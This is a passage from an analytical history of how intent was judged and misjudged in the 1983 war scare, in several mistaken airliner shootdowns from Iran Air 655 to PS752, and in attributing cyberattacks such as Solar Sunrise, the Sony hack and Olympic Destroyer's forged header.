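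Soviet leaders held to the spy theory. The military and the KGB, the Soviet security service, told the Politburo in a secret memorandum that the flight was a "dual-purpose political provocation". They argued that the Americans would gain intelligence if the plane got through and material for a campaign against the Soviet Union if it did not. Reagan's speeches then seemed to confirm this. On 19 September Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East German security chief in private that Soviet forces would not have fired had they known it was a passenger plane. His remark is more credible than Ogarkov's press conference because he had no foreign public to persuade.

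The public case for the theory was weak. A 20 September article in the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* claimed that the flight was timed to coincide with the passage of an American spy satellite. The CIA (1983) replied that there were so many satellites in orbit that the Soviets could find one near virtually any event.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September Oko, a Soviet satellite early warning system about a year old, reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. According to the historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the system could give at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided immediately that the alarm was false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says instead that he broke protocol by not informing his superiors. Miles's version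 is better documented, since he cites an interview with Petrov and an article by the commander of the Soviet missile defence forces.

Petrov said in interviews after the Cold War that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five. He also distrusted the system because it was so new. Miles describes the alarm as a "mass launch", which would make Petrov's decision harder to understand. If Petrov's account is right, his reasoning was sound, because five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. A real first strike was therefore unlikely to involve so few, whereas a fault could produce almost any number.

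The threshold rule does little to help an officer in this position, because a false alarm and a miss might both end in nuclear war. His decision then depends heavily on how probable he thought an attack was beforehand. Miles infers that the General Staff also thought an attack improbable, since officers who constantly feared a surprise attack would have challenged such a quick dismissal. This is plausible, but Petrov had already judged the alarm false when it reached them, and how they would have treated one he had endorsed is unknown. In a review of Miles's article, *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) suggests that the episode may reveal more about stability in a crisis than the better-known scare that followed in November.

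### Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO held Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons by exchanging messages, without sending troops into the field. In the 1983 scenario, wars in the Middle East spread to Europe, Soviet forces invaded West Germany, and NATO replied with chemical and then nuclear weapons. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, although a British report dates its start to 2 November.

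That year's exercise used new message formats, and on paper NATO's forces moved up through the alert phases from normal readiness instead of starting at general alert, as they had before. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Earlier that autumn, in the same series of exercises, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

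The Soviet response was also unusual. A second State Department *Editorial Note* quotes at length from a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advises the White House. The Board found that the Soviets had put parts of at least two air armies on alert, suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them.

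On 5 November, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned from an NSA report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November. He calculated that, if the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 armed aircraft were ready to take off within 30 minutes. When his commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, Perroots said the evidence did not justify it.

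Perroots gave the right advice, but he did not know the full extent of the Soviet alert. The NSA did not report until 2 December that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also been on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote in 1989 that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" had he known this. The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". His account is still sensitive. According to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025), the State Department removed 15 pages on the exercise from its published history after a court upheld the CIA's refusal to declassify his analysis.

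### How close it came to war

American intelligence agencies at first dismissed the idea that the Soviets had been afraid. In estimates from May and August 1984, they judged that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that Moscow's talk of war was propaganda. They argued in part that a government expecting an attack would have put far more than selected air units on alert.

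The Board disagreed after reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Its criticism of the earlier estimates is persuasive. Analysts had admitted that they knew little about how the Politburo made decisions, but still wrote as though they were sure what it believed. They had also never specified what a frightened but cautious Soviet Union would do. Such a government might well prepare a limited force in secret, so that it could retaliate without provoking the attack it feared. The Board was more careful than some of its later readers about how frightened the Soviets were. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had worried them, but found the depth of the worry "difficult to gauge".

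Miles argues that the war scare is a myth, using archives from the Soviet Union's former allies that the Board could not see. Much of the popular story goes back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He described a telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and linked it to RYaN, a Soviet-led project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Miles counts four published versions of the story that all rest on Gordievsky's memory, so a reader who treats them as separate confirmations repeats the double counting seen in the Gulf of Tonkin. He shows that RYaN was still a research project. Its planners wanted computers to weigh signs such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock, but did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986.

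The East German military knew the script for Able Archer in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a genuine release order. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner went down, but none over Able Archer. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the matter never came before it.

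Miles's argument about timing is weaker. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, and that frightened commanders would not have relaxed then. But the Board found that flight training in East Germany returned to normal only on 11 November, when the exercise ended, and Miles elsewhere gives 7 to 11 November as the period of simulated nuclear use. Discrediting Gordievsky also does not explain away the air force alerts, which the NSA detected independently of him. Several of Miles's witnesses were senior Soviet officers speaking years later, with reputations to protect, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed.

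The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Board wrote mainly about military commanders, who may have feared an attack and took precautions. Miles's best evidence concerns the political leaders, who alone could order a pre-emptive strike and who seem to have paid the exercise no attention, so the two sides could both be right. The State Department's historians conclude that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than in earlier years, but that the reason remains unclear. On this evidence, Able Archer did not bring Soviet leaders close to launching a war. The danger was that Perroots might have recommended a matching alert, which Soviet commanders could have taken as confirmation that the exercise was cover for an attack.

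Reagan came to take the fear seriously. Jones and colleagues report that in June 1984, after reading a CIA memorandum on Soviet war preparations, he called them "really scary". Torigian thinks this belief helped persuade him to seek steadier relations with Moscow. But Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, said in 1988 that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second.

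The Politburo was still dealing with Flight 007 when it discussed national security on 24 November. It decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft if it strayed into Soviet airspace in the same way.

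## Airliners shot down by mistake: Iran Air 655, MH17 and PS752

On 3 July 1988, less than five years after a Soviet fighter brought down Flight 007, the American cruiser USS Vincennes made a similar mistake. It shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Air defence crews also hit Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran in 2020, and an Azerbaijan Airlines plane near Grozny, in southern Russia, in 2024. In all four cases the crews probably thought they were shooting at a military target. Their governments responded very differently, which affected whether others believed the shootdown was an error.

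### Iran Air 655

The Vincennes was in the Gulf to help protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the Stark, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser was exchanging fire with the boats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner.

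The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data and every button its operators pressed, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty could check the crew's testimony almost second by second in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

An operator looked up the new contact in a list of scheduled flights. He then saw an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use, and he announced an F-14. The airliner never sent that code. Fogarty's explanation is that the operator had selected the contact as it left the runway, but the device that interrogates aircraft stayed pointed at the airfield until someone moved it by hand. For almost 90 seconds, a military plane on the ground could have answered in the airliner's place, and atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying signals unusually far.

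A more serious error followed in the last two minutes. The airliner climbed throughout its flight. The ship's system recorded it at 9,200 feet when it was 22 nautical miles away, 11,230 feet at 16 miles and 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile. But a petty officer began reporting over an internal circuit that the plane was descending and gaining speed, and by the end he was yelling. The captain's air defence adviser passed this on as fact, although the screen in front of him showed the opposite.

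Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. He had announced he would fire when the plane was 20 miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it to confirm that it was a fighter. He gave the order when it was about ten miles away.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused the figures for range and altitude. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1* gives a different explanation: Rogers asked about the contact by its original track number, 4474, which the computers had since reassigned to an American navy jet, and was told it was descending at 450 knots.

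Fogarty's timeline gives this version some support. An operator briefly called up track 4474 when it belonged to a plane 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, but the airliner was flying at about 385. But one wrong reading could not have produced a whole series of reports that the plane was descending. The two explanations are compatible, since a wrong reading may have started the belief and expectation may have kept anyone from checking it. Expectation also affected the crew's memory. Several of them remembered the plane being at about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, when it was at about 13,000. Fogarty concluded that one of them was remembering its altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell.

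Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that these errors probably made no difference. He wrote that an attacker could use a civilian code or fly along a commercial air corridor to confuse its target. He thought Rogers had every right to keep suspecting the plane, since "the proof never came" that it was not hostile.

Crowe was right that an attacker could have transmitted a civilian code, climbed steadily and stayed inside the corridor, but an airliner was far more likely to do so. Each of these observations therefore had a likelihood ratio below one and should have reduced the suspicion of an attack. The captain of the frigate Sides, which was tracking the same contact, judged it to be an airliner, but he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. On the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and called out that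 it might be a commercial plane, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

An attack was also less likely to begin with than it seemed in the ship's control room. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, while Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986. The gun battle was a good reason to raise the estimate, because Iran had sent up fighters during a clash with the US Navy in April. Intelligence warnings about the 4 July weekend and the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas were also good reasons. But none of this made an attack the only reasonable explanation for a plane leaving an international airport.

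Rogers also had to consider the consequences of being wrong. Suppose the contact was either an attacker that would kill 37 sailors, as many as died on the Stark, or an airliner with 290 people on board. If every life counts equally, firing leads to fewer expected deaths only when the probability of an attack exceeds 290/(290 + 37), or 89%. The Navy could reasonably expect a worse attack, which would lower this threshold. Nobody on the ship had time for such a calculation, but the people who wrote the rules did, and after the Stark they had concentrated on the danger of firing too late. Fogarty found that ships in the Gulf had too little information about airline schedules, routes and codes. Their command had first sent them flight times on 28 June, five days before the shootdown.

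The United States admitted the same day that it had destroyed an airliner, but much of its first account was false. Crowe told reporters that the plane had been outside the commercial corridor and descending towards the ship at about 450 knots. As Fogarty's team was finishing its investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* asked whether the claims about speed, descent and fighter signals were true. The Vincennes crew had reported a descending F-14 to their superiors, so Crowe was probably repeating their error in good faith. The Pentagon published data contradicting his account in August and also cleared the captain and crew. General George Crist, the regional commander, had wanted to send the air defence adviser a private letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense cancelled it on Crowe's recommendation. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy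 Without Blame*, a commentator complained that the investigation had held no American at fault and had blamed Iran.

Iranian leaders said the attack was deliberate. They could not believe that the crew of such an advanced warship had mistaken a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. President Reagan had used the same argument against the Soviet pilot in 1983, and it was wrong both times. American conduct after the shootdown gave Iran more reasons for distrust. Reagan expressed regret but made no formal apology, and the Navy later decorated Rogers for his period in command. The crew had claimed in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but in 1992 Crowe conceded on American television that it had been in Iranian waters. This concealment is evidence that officials were protecting the Navy's reputation, but only weak evidence of what Rogers believed when he fired.

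Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Iran's suspicion may also have helped end its war with Iraq. Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution two weeks after the shootdown, and historians often cite its fear that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side as one of the reasons.

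### MH17

On 17 July 2014, Flight MH17, on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, broke up over eastern Ukraine, where separatists backed by Russia were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died, including 196 Dutch citizens. There is overwhelming evidence about whose missile hit the plane, but much less about what the missile crew thought they were shooting at.

According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the weapon was a Buk, a Russian-designed anti-aircraft missile, fired from a farm field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. The judges relied on several kinds of evidence:

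- Pathologists took a bow-tie-shaped metal fragment from the body of a crew member in the cockpit. Only one type of Buk warhead contains fragments of that shape. Wreckage also held two pieces of a Buk missile, one of them in the groove of a cockpit window.
- Photographs of a smoke trail, taken from two towns at about the time of the crash, give two lines of sight that cross just west of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images show a scorched patch in the field that was not there the day before the crash.
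- In phone calls that morning, which were intercepted, separatists discussed bringing a Buk to the area. The phones of the men escorting it connected to masts along the route, and bystanders filmed the launcher on the way.
- A separatist fighter, known in court only as M58, heard the launch, watched the plane fall and then saw the launcher with one missile missing. A video from the next morning also shows it one missile short.

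The court found that the separatists, after heavy losses to Ukrainian air strikes, had brought the launcher from Russia the night before the crash and rushed it back afterwards. It also found that Russia had exercised overall control over the separatists' self-proclaimed Donetsk People's Republic since mid-May 2014.

Russia blamed Ukraine from the start. On the night of the crash, President Vladimir Putin said the state over whose territory it happened was responsible. Four days later, the Russian Defence Ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been near the airliner. In 2015 Almaz-Antey, the state-owned company that makes the Buk, accepted that a Buk had hit the plane but placed the launch near a different village, Zaroshchenske, which Russia said was under Ukrainian control. The suspected weapon differed between these accounts, but both implicated Ukraine. The judges found that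 material from the Russian authorities had repeatedly proved to be forged or showed signs of tampering. They did not dismiss Almaz-Antey's calculations merely because the state owned the company, but independent experts could not reproduce them.

The defence also suggested that a Ukrainian Buk crew had been aiming at an Air India plane further east and hit MH17 by accident. The missile's guidance system rules this out, because the launcher illuminates the target with a narrow radar beam and the missile follows the reflection. A beam pointing east at the Air India plane could not have bounced off MH17, which was approaching from the northwest. The Air India plane was also far out of range.

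In November 2022 the court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko of murder and of causing the crash, and sentenced them in their absence to life imprisonment. It acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, because it found no evidence that he had contributed to the launch or could have prevented it. None of the four belonged to the launcher's crew, whom nobody has publicly identified. The judges also did not know who gave the order to fire or why.

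They nevertheless concluded that the crew had mistaken MH17 for a military aircraft. M58 said the separatists were joyful when they thought they had hit a military plane, then horrified when they realised it was an airliner. The separatists had already shot down several Ukrainian aircraft and had wanted the launcher for protection against air strikes. They had no apparent reason to destroy an airliner. This is good circumstantial evidence, but no record of the crew's radar display has come to light, whereas the tapes from the Vincennes survived. The court's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) therefore leaves open why the crew aimed at MH17.

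The murder convictions are compatible with an honest mistake about the target. Firing a Buk takes preparation and several deliberate steps, and the judges reasoned that anyone who fires one at an aircraft intends to kill the people in it. The accused had no legal right to kill the crew of a military plane either. The terms "murder" and "premeditation" in the verdict therefore do not imply that somebody had planned to kill airline passengers, and the judges treated the mistake as reducing the degree of blame.

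Some officials suspected that the downing of MH17 was part of a plan. In August 2014 Valentyn Nalyvaichenko, the head of Ukraine's security service, claimed that the launcher's crew had meant to shoot down a Russian airliner, to give Moscow a reason to invade, but had set up near the wrong village. The court's findings contradict this false-flag theory. Intercepted calls show that commanders sent the launcher to guard a corridor they were fighting to hold, and that it went to the intended location.

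Russia's denial of any involvement had legal consequences. Soldiers in an international war can sometimes claim immunity from prosecution for taking part in the fighting. The judges held that the accused could not, because Russia did not accept the separatists as part of its forces and the men denied belonging to them. The judges also treated the hasty removal of the launcher as an aggravating factor. AVweb reported that Russia called the trial one of the most scandalous in legal history.

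Two international rulings followed in 2025. On 12 May the Council of the ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, upheld claims by Australia and the Netherlands. ICAO said the case depended on an article of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, that requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia had stopped taking part in the proceedings in the summer of 2024, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014* (2025). It later appealed the ruling to the International Court of Justice.

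On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible for the shootdown. Its judges thought the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military plane, but did not accept this as an excuse. The Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) adds that the court held Russia responsible for the further suffering it had caused the relatives by denying involvement and obstructing the investigations. A Kremlin spokesman said Moscow would ignore the ruling. The relatives still want an admission, and in letters quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*, they asked for one to be part of any peace deal over Ukraine.

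### PS752

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq to retaliate for the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Its air defences were on high alert for a counterattack, but the authorities left Tehran's airspace open to airliners. A few hours later the Revolutionary Guards fired two Tor missiles at PS752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died, many of them Canadian citizens or residents.

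Iranian officials blamed a technical fault and mentioned an engine fire. The head of the civil aviation authority said a missile strike was scientifically impossible. On 9 January the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said intelligence from several sources pointed to an Iranian missile, but added that the shootdown "may well have been unintentional". Iran admitted firing on 11 January and called it human error. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile, lost contact with his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. He also said he had told senior officials the probable cause on the day of the crash. Some people in the government therefore knew the public account was false while others, perhaps including the aviation chief, were still defending it.

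In March 2021 Iranian accident investigators said that the launcher's crew had moved it and failed to realign it with north, leaving its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. A plane climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be approaching from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission.

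The alignment error explains why the operator misjudged the aircraft's direction, but little else. It would not have made an airliner climbing at an ordinary speed look like a cruise missile, which normally flies low, and several other airliners had left the same airport safely that morning. The second missile came roughly half a minute after the first, so the air-defence crew had a little more time to reconsider than the ten seconds Hajizadeh described. These gaps are compatible with panic and poor training, but they also gave the victims' families grounds for suspicion, as did Iran's clearing of the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it properly. In 2021 Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, said he believed the attack was intentional.

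Within a few weeks, Canadian institutions reached different conclusions about whether Iran shot down PS752 deliberately. In May 2021 an Ontario judge found it more likely than not that the attack was intentional, and ruled that it was an act of terrorism. He later awarded C$107 million to relatives of six victims. Iran had not defended the case, so the judge heard evidence from only one side. In June a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government, with access to classified intelligence, found no evidence of premeditation. It blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for recklessness and incompetence, both in leaving the airspace open and in their control of the launcher. The team's conclusion is better supported, but the lack of evidence of premeditation counts for less than usual because Iran controlled the witnesses, the launcher and the crash site.

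An Iranian military court sentenced ten members of the armed forces over the downing of PS752 in April 2023, and the association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham. That July, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice. The four countries began a second case at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in January 2024. Iran objected that the ICAO Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected the objection in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the following month.

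### How denial affects the judgement of intent

| Flight | What the crew apparently thought it was | First official account | Time before the state admitted firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | An attacking F-14 | Self-defence against a descending plane | Same day |
| MH17 | A Ukrainian military aircraft | Ukraine was responsible | No admission |
| PS752 | A cruise missile | Technical fault | Three days |
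| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | A Ukrainian drone | Bird strike | Over nine months |

Denial is only weak evidence of malice, and this was true of the Soviet lies about Flight 007. In an invented example, 80% of governments that had killed airline passengers by mistake would deny it, as would 95% of those that had killed them on purpose. A denial would then raise a 5% suspicion of deliberate killing only to about 6%, while an immediate admission would lower it to just over 1%. The asymmetry holds whenever most governments would lie about killing passengers, whether they did it by mistake or on purpose. The main harm in denying an accident is therefore that the government gives up the best evidence that it was an accident.

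Denial also makes it harder to establish the truth later. While a government insists that nobody fired, it cannot produce the missile crew, radar data or orders that might show how the mistake happened. It may also stay away from court, as Iran did in Ontario. Outsiders then have to infer what the crew believed from the conduct of officials who were trying to protect themselves and may not have known about the launch until afterwards.

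Promptly admitting a shootdown does not always remove the suspicion that it was deliberate. The United States acknowledged within hours that it had shot down Flight 655 and published its radar data within seven weeks, yet Iran still called the act deliberate. Iran already regarded the United States as an enemy, and an inquiry in which the American military cleared its own officers was unlikely to change Iran's view.

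Azerbaijan reacted differently when it lost one of its own planes. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet was approaching Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack when Russian air defences damaged it. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's aviation agency first suggested a bird strike. Three days later Putin apologised to President Ilham Aliyev that the incident had occurred in Russian airspace, but did not admit that Russia had caused it. The next day Aliyev said that fire from the ground had hit the plane and that he did not think it was deliberate. He complained that people in Russia had tried to hush the matter up with absurd theories. Relations between the countries deteriorated through much of 2025. In October Putin told Aliyev that two Russian missiles, fired at Ukrainian drones, had exploded about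 ten metres from the plane, and he promised compensation.

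## How cyberattacks are attributed to states, and how attribution fails

Investigators of the MH17 shootdown identified the missile from fragments in the wreckage, and the main doubt was what its crew had believed. After a cyberattack, the attacker's identity is often in doubt too, because investigators have to infer it from files, internet addresses and log entries, all of which an attacker can copy or invent.

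### From a hacked computer to a government

*Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a guide for security analysts, summarises Rid and Buchanan's division of attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators examine the technical details of the incident. At the operational level, they characterise the wider campaign and the group running it. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why the operation matters politically.

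Investigators usually start by comparing the malicious software's code, encryption and method of deleting files with those of earlier samples, because programmers reuse their own work. Similarities can also arise because programmers reuse other people's code. Two components of Olympic Destroyer, the malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics, shared code with several known families only because their developers had all used the same open-source tool, according to Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky. Once a sample is public, anyone can easily copy from it.

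Investigators then trace the servers that controlled the attack. In the Olympic case, a hacked hotel server in South Korea was communicating with a machine in Argentina. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes how Kaspersky traced the machine's purchase through a Bulgarian reseller to a buyer with a Norwegian internet address. The address belonged to NordVPN, which hides its customers' locations and accepts bitcoin. A related website name had Swedish contact details, and its owner's email address led to a small network in Kazakhstan. The trail ended there, and any private customer could afford this sort of disguise.

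Analysts can infer something about attackers from their working hours and language. Kaspersky plotted the Olympic attackers' activity by hour and found that they were busiest outside Korean office hours, which could reflect their time zone or a wish to avoid notice. Attackers can easily fake a schedule for a few days, but doing so over a long campaign means keeping a whole team on night shifts. They can plant a few foreign words in a program in minutes, but consistently imitating the mistakes a foreign speaker would make is harder.

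The choice of targets is harder to fake, because an attacker who wants particular secrets has to attack the systems that hold them. Motive is less reliable evidence, because several governments may want the same thing, and a third party can time its attack to coincide with a dispute between others.

The best evidence comes from inside the attacker's own networks. An intelligence agency that is already watching a hacking unit may read the operators' orders or see them prepare the attack. To fake this evidence, the attackers would have to know they were being watched and stage false activity for the agency to see. The Cipher Brief therefore suggests that some false flags are meant to make the public doubt an attribution, and so weaken the political will to respond, rather than to fool intelligence services.

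Even a known state hacker may be working for private gain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that criminal groups sometimes consist of state hackers who are moonlighting.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 of the US Department of Defense's unclassified computer systems. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf and preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, which was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, found that the intruders had come through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The National Security Archive (2023) quotes John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, calling the intrusions "the most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had yet seen. The FBI's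 *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), an internal memo of 18 February, reports that their scale and timing had raised major concerns.

The suspicion of Iraq was reasonable but rested on weak evidence. The intruders had reached logistics and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy its forces, an obvious target for an Iraqi agent. But they got in through a flaw in the Solaris operating system that administrators had been told in December to patch, so the break-ins required little skill. The dispute over inspections had been escalating since the previous autumn, so hackers with no interest in Iraq could easily have struck during it. The Emirati provider stood out because officials were already thinking about Iraq, but it was only one stop on a route that, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, also included sites in Germany, France, Israel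 and Taiwan.

Investigators sought nine court orders to trace the intruders. Meanwhile they let the intrusions continue, but steered the intruders towards systems that were already compromised and gave them essentially worthless files to download. After about three weeks the trail led to a house in Cloverdale, California. Two local teenagers had carried out the intrusions under the guidance of an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum.

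Officials had been more careful in public than Hamre's description suggests. When the story broke, they said there was no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the Gulf deployments, according to Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998). Watching the intruders for three weeks left them inside military networks throughout, but this did little harm compared with retaliating against Iraq for something three teenagers had done.

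### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures Entertainment and stole large amounts of private data. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. In a statement published as U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, it gave three grounds:

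- The malware resembled other malware that the FBI knew North Koreans had written.
- Internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure.
- The tools resembled those North Korea had used against South Korean banks and media outlets in March 2013.

The first and third grounds overlap because both concern similar software. All three also depend on earlier attributions to North Korea. If those were wrong, the three grounds for blaming it for the Sony attack would all fail. The FBI said it had further evidence but could not publish it without exposing sensitive sources and methods.

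Many outside experts were unconvinced that North Korea was behind the Sony hack. Marc Rogers, a security researcher at CloudFlare, argued that the attackers knew Sony's network and passwords so well that a disgruntled employee was the simplest explanation. Quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Sony hack* (2014), he conceded that an outsider could have built up this knowledge over time. The same article warned that a counterattack on the wrong party could needlessly provoke North Korea. The security firm Norse briefed the FBI on its theory that laid-off Sony staff had worked with hackers. According to *Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack* (2014), another firm, Taia Global, checked the errors in the attackers' English for signs of four native languages. It concluded that the attackers were most likely Russian and possibly, but not likely, Korean.

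The doubters were right that the published evidence was thin, but some overstated their case. *Experts* (2014), an article on Military.com, reports that Norse's chief executive said North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible. Norse could not know that without seeing the evidence the FBI had withheld. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert who agreed with the FBI, pointed out in The Christian Science Monitor's *Was North Korea behind the Sony hack* that American intelligence agencies watched North Korea closely. The critics' theories also conflicted, since Taia pointed to Russians and Norse to former Sony employees.

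Much stronger evidence appeared in September 2018, when American prosecutors published a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* summarises the allegations. Park had worked for a front company linked to North Korean military intelligence and belonged to a hacking team known as the Lazarus Group. The group had broken into Sony's network by sending malware to employees, which would explain how outsiders came to know the network so well. Some of the aliases and accounts used in the Sony attack reappeared in emails to American defence contractors, and the senders had sometimes logged in from North Korean IP addresses.

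At about the time of the Sony attack, the group also targeted a British company producing a drama series about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea. This is hard to reconcile with the insider theory, because a dismissed Sony employee had no obvious reason to attack a British television company. No court has tested the allegations, and they come from the same government that made the original accusation. But they link specific accounts to specific attacks, and investigators gave security companies details of those accounts to help the companies with their own inquiries.

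### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, malware called Olympic Destroyer knocked out Wi-Fi, display screens and the website from which spectators printed their tickets. It also stopped the lifts at one ski resort. Within days, security companies published conflicting evidence about its origin. Intezer reported links to Chinese groups. Researchers at Cisco saw similarities with NotPetya, malware that Western governments blamed on Russia, and Recorded Future found similarities with the Lazarus Group's code. Microsoft said Olympic Destroyer contained a particular hacking tool, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

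Kaspersky then found what looked like proof against North Korea. Programs made with Microsoft's standard development tools usually contain a hidden block of data called the Rich header, which records which tools and versions were used to build them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware. Kaspersky's comparison system found no match with any other file, malicious or clean.

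Some of its researchers remained sceptical, partly because North Korea had little reason to attack a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. Olympic Destroyer's password, "123", was also unlike those of Lazarus, which protected its programs with passwords of 30 or more characters.

The researchers therefore checked the header against the program itself. The header indicated that the program had been built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the program referred to a Windows component released after that version, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. When the researchers built a similar program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header, which showed that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the file.

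They also found a second version of the wiper without the forged header. Its timestamp was 10:42 GMT on the day of the attack, and it started shutting down computers immediately instead of waiting an hour. Kaspersky thinks the attackers rushed to make it before the ceremony and forgot to add the forged header. The timestamp could also be false, but that would not affect the mismatch inside the first file.

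A perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems, because although two unrelated programs would almost never share such a header by chance, another attacker could have copied it. Suppose Lazarus would always leave this header, and one in twenty other attackers would copy it. The likelihood ratio is then only 20, which raises a prior of 10% to 69%. A more unusual header would not make the match stronger evidence, because it would be just as easy to copy.

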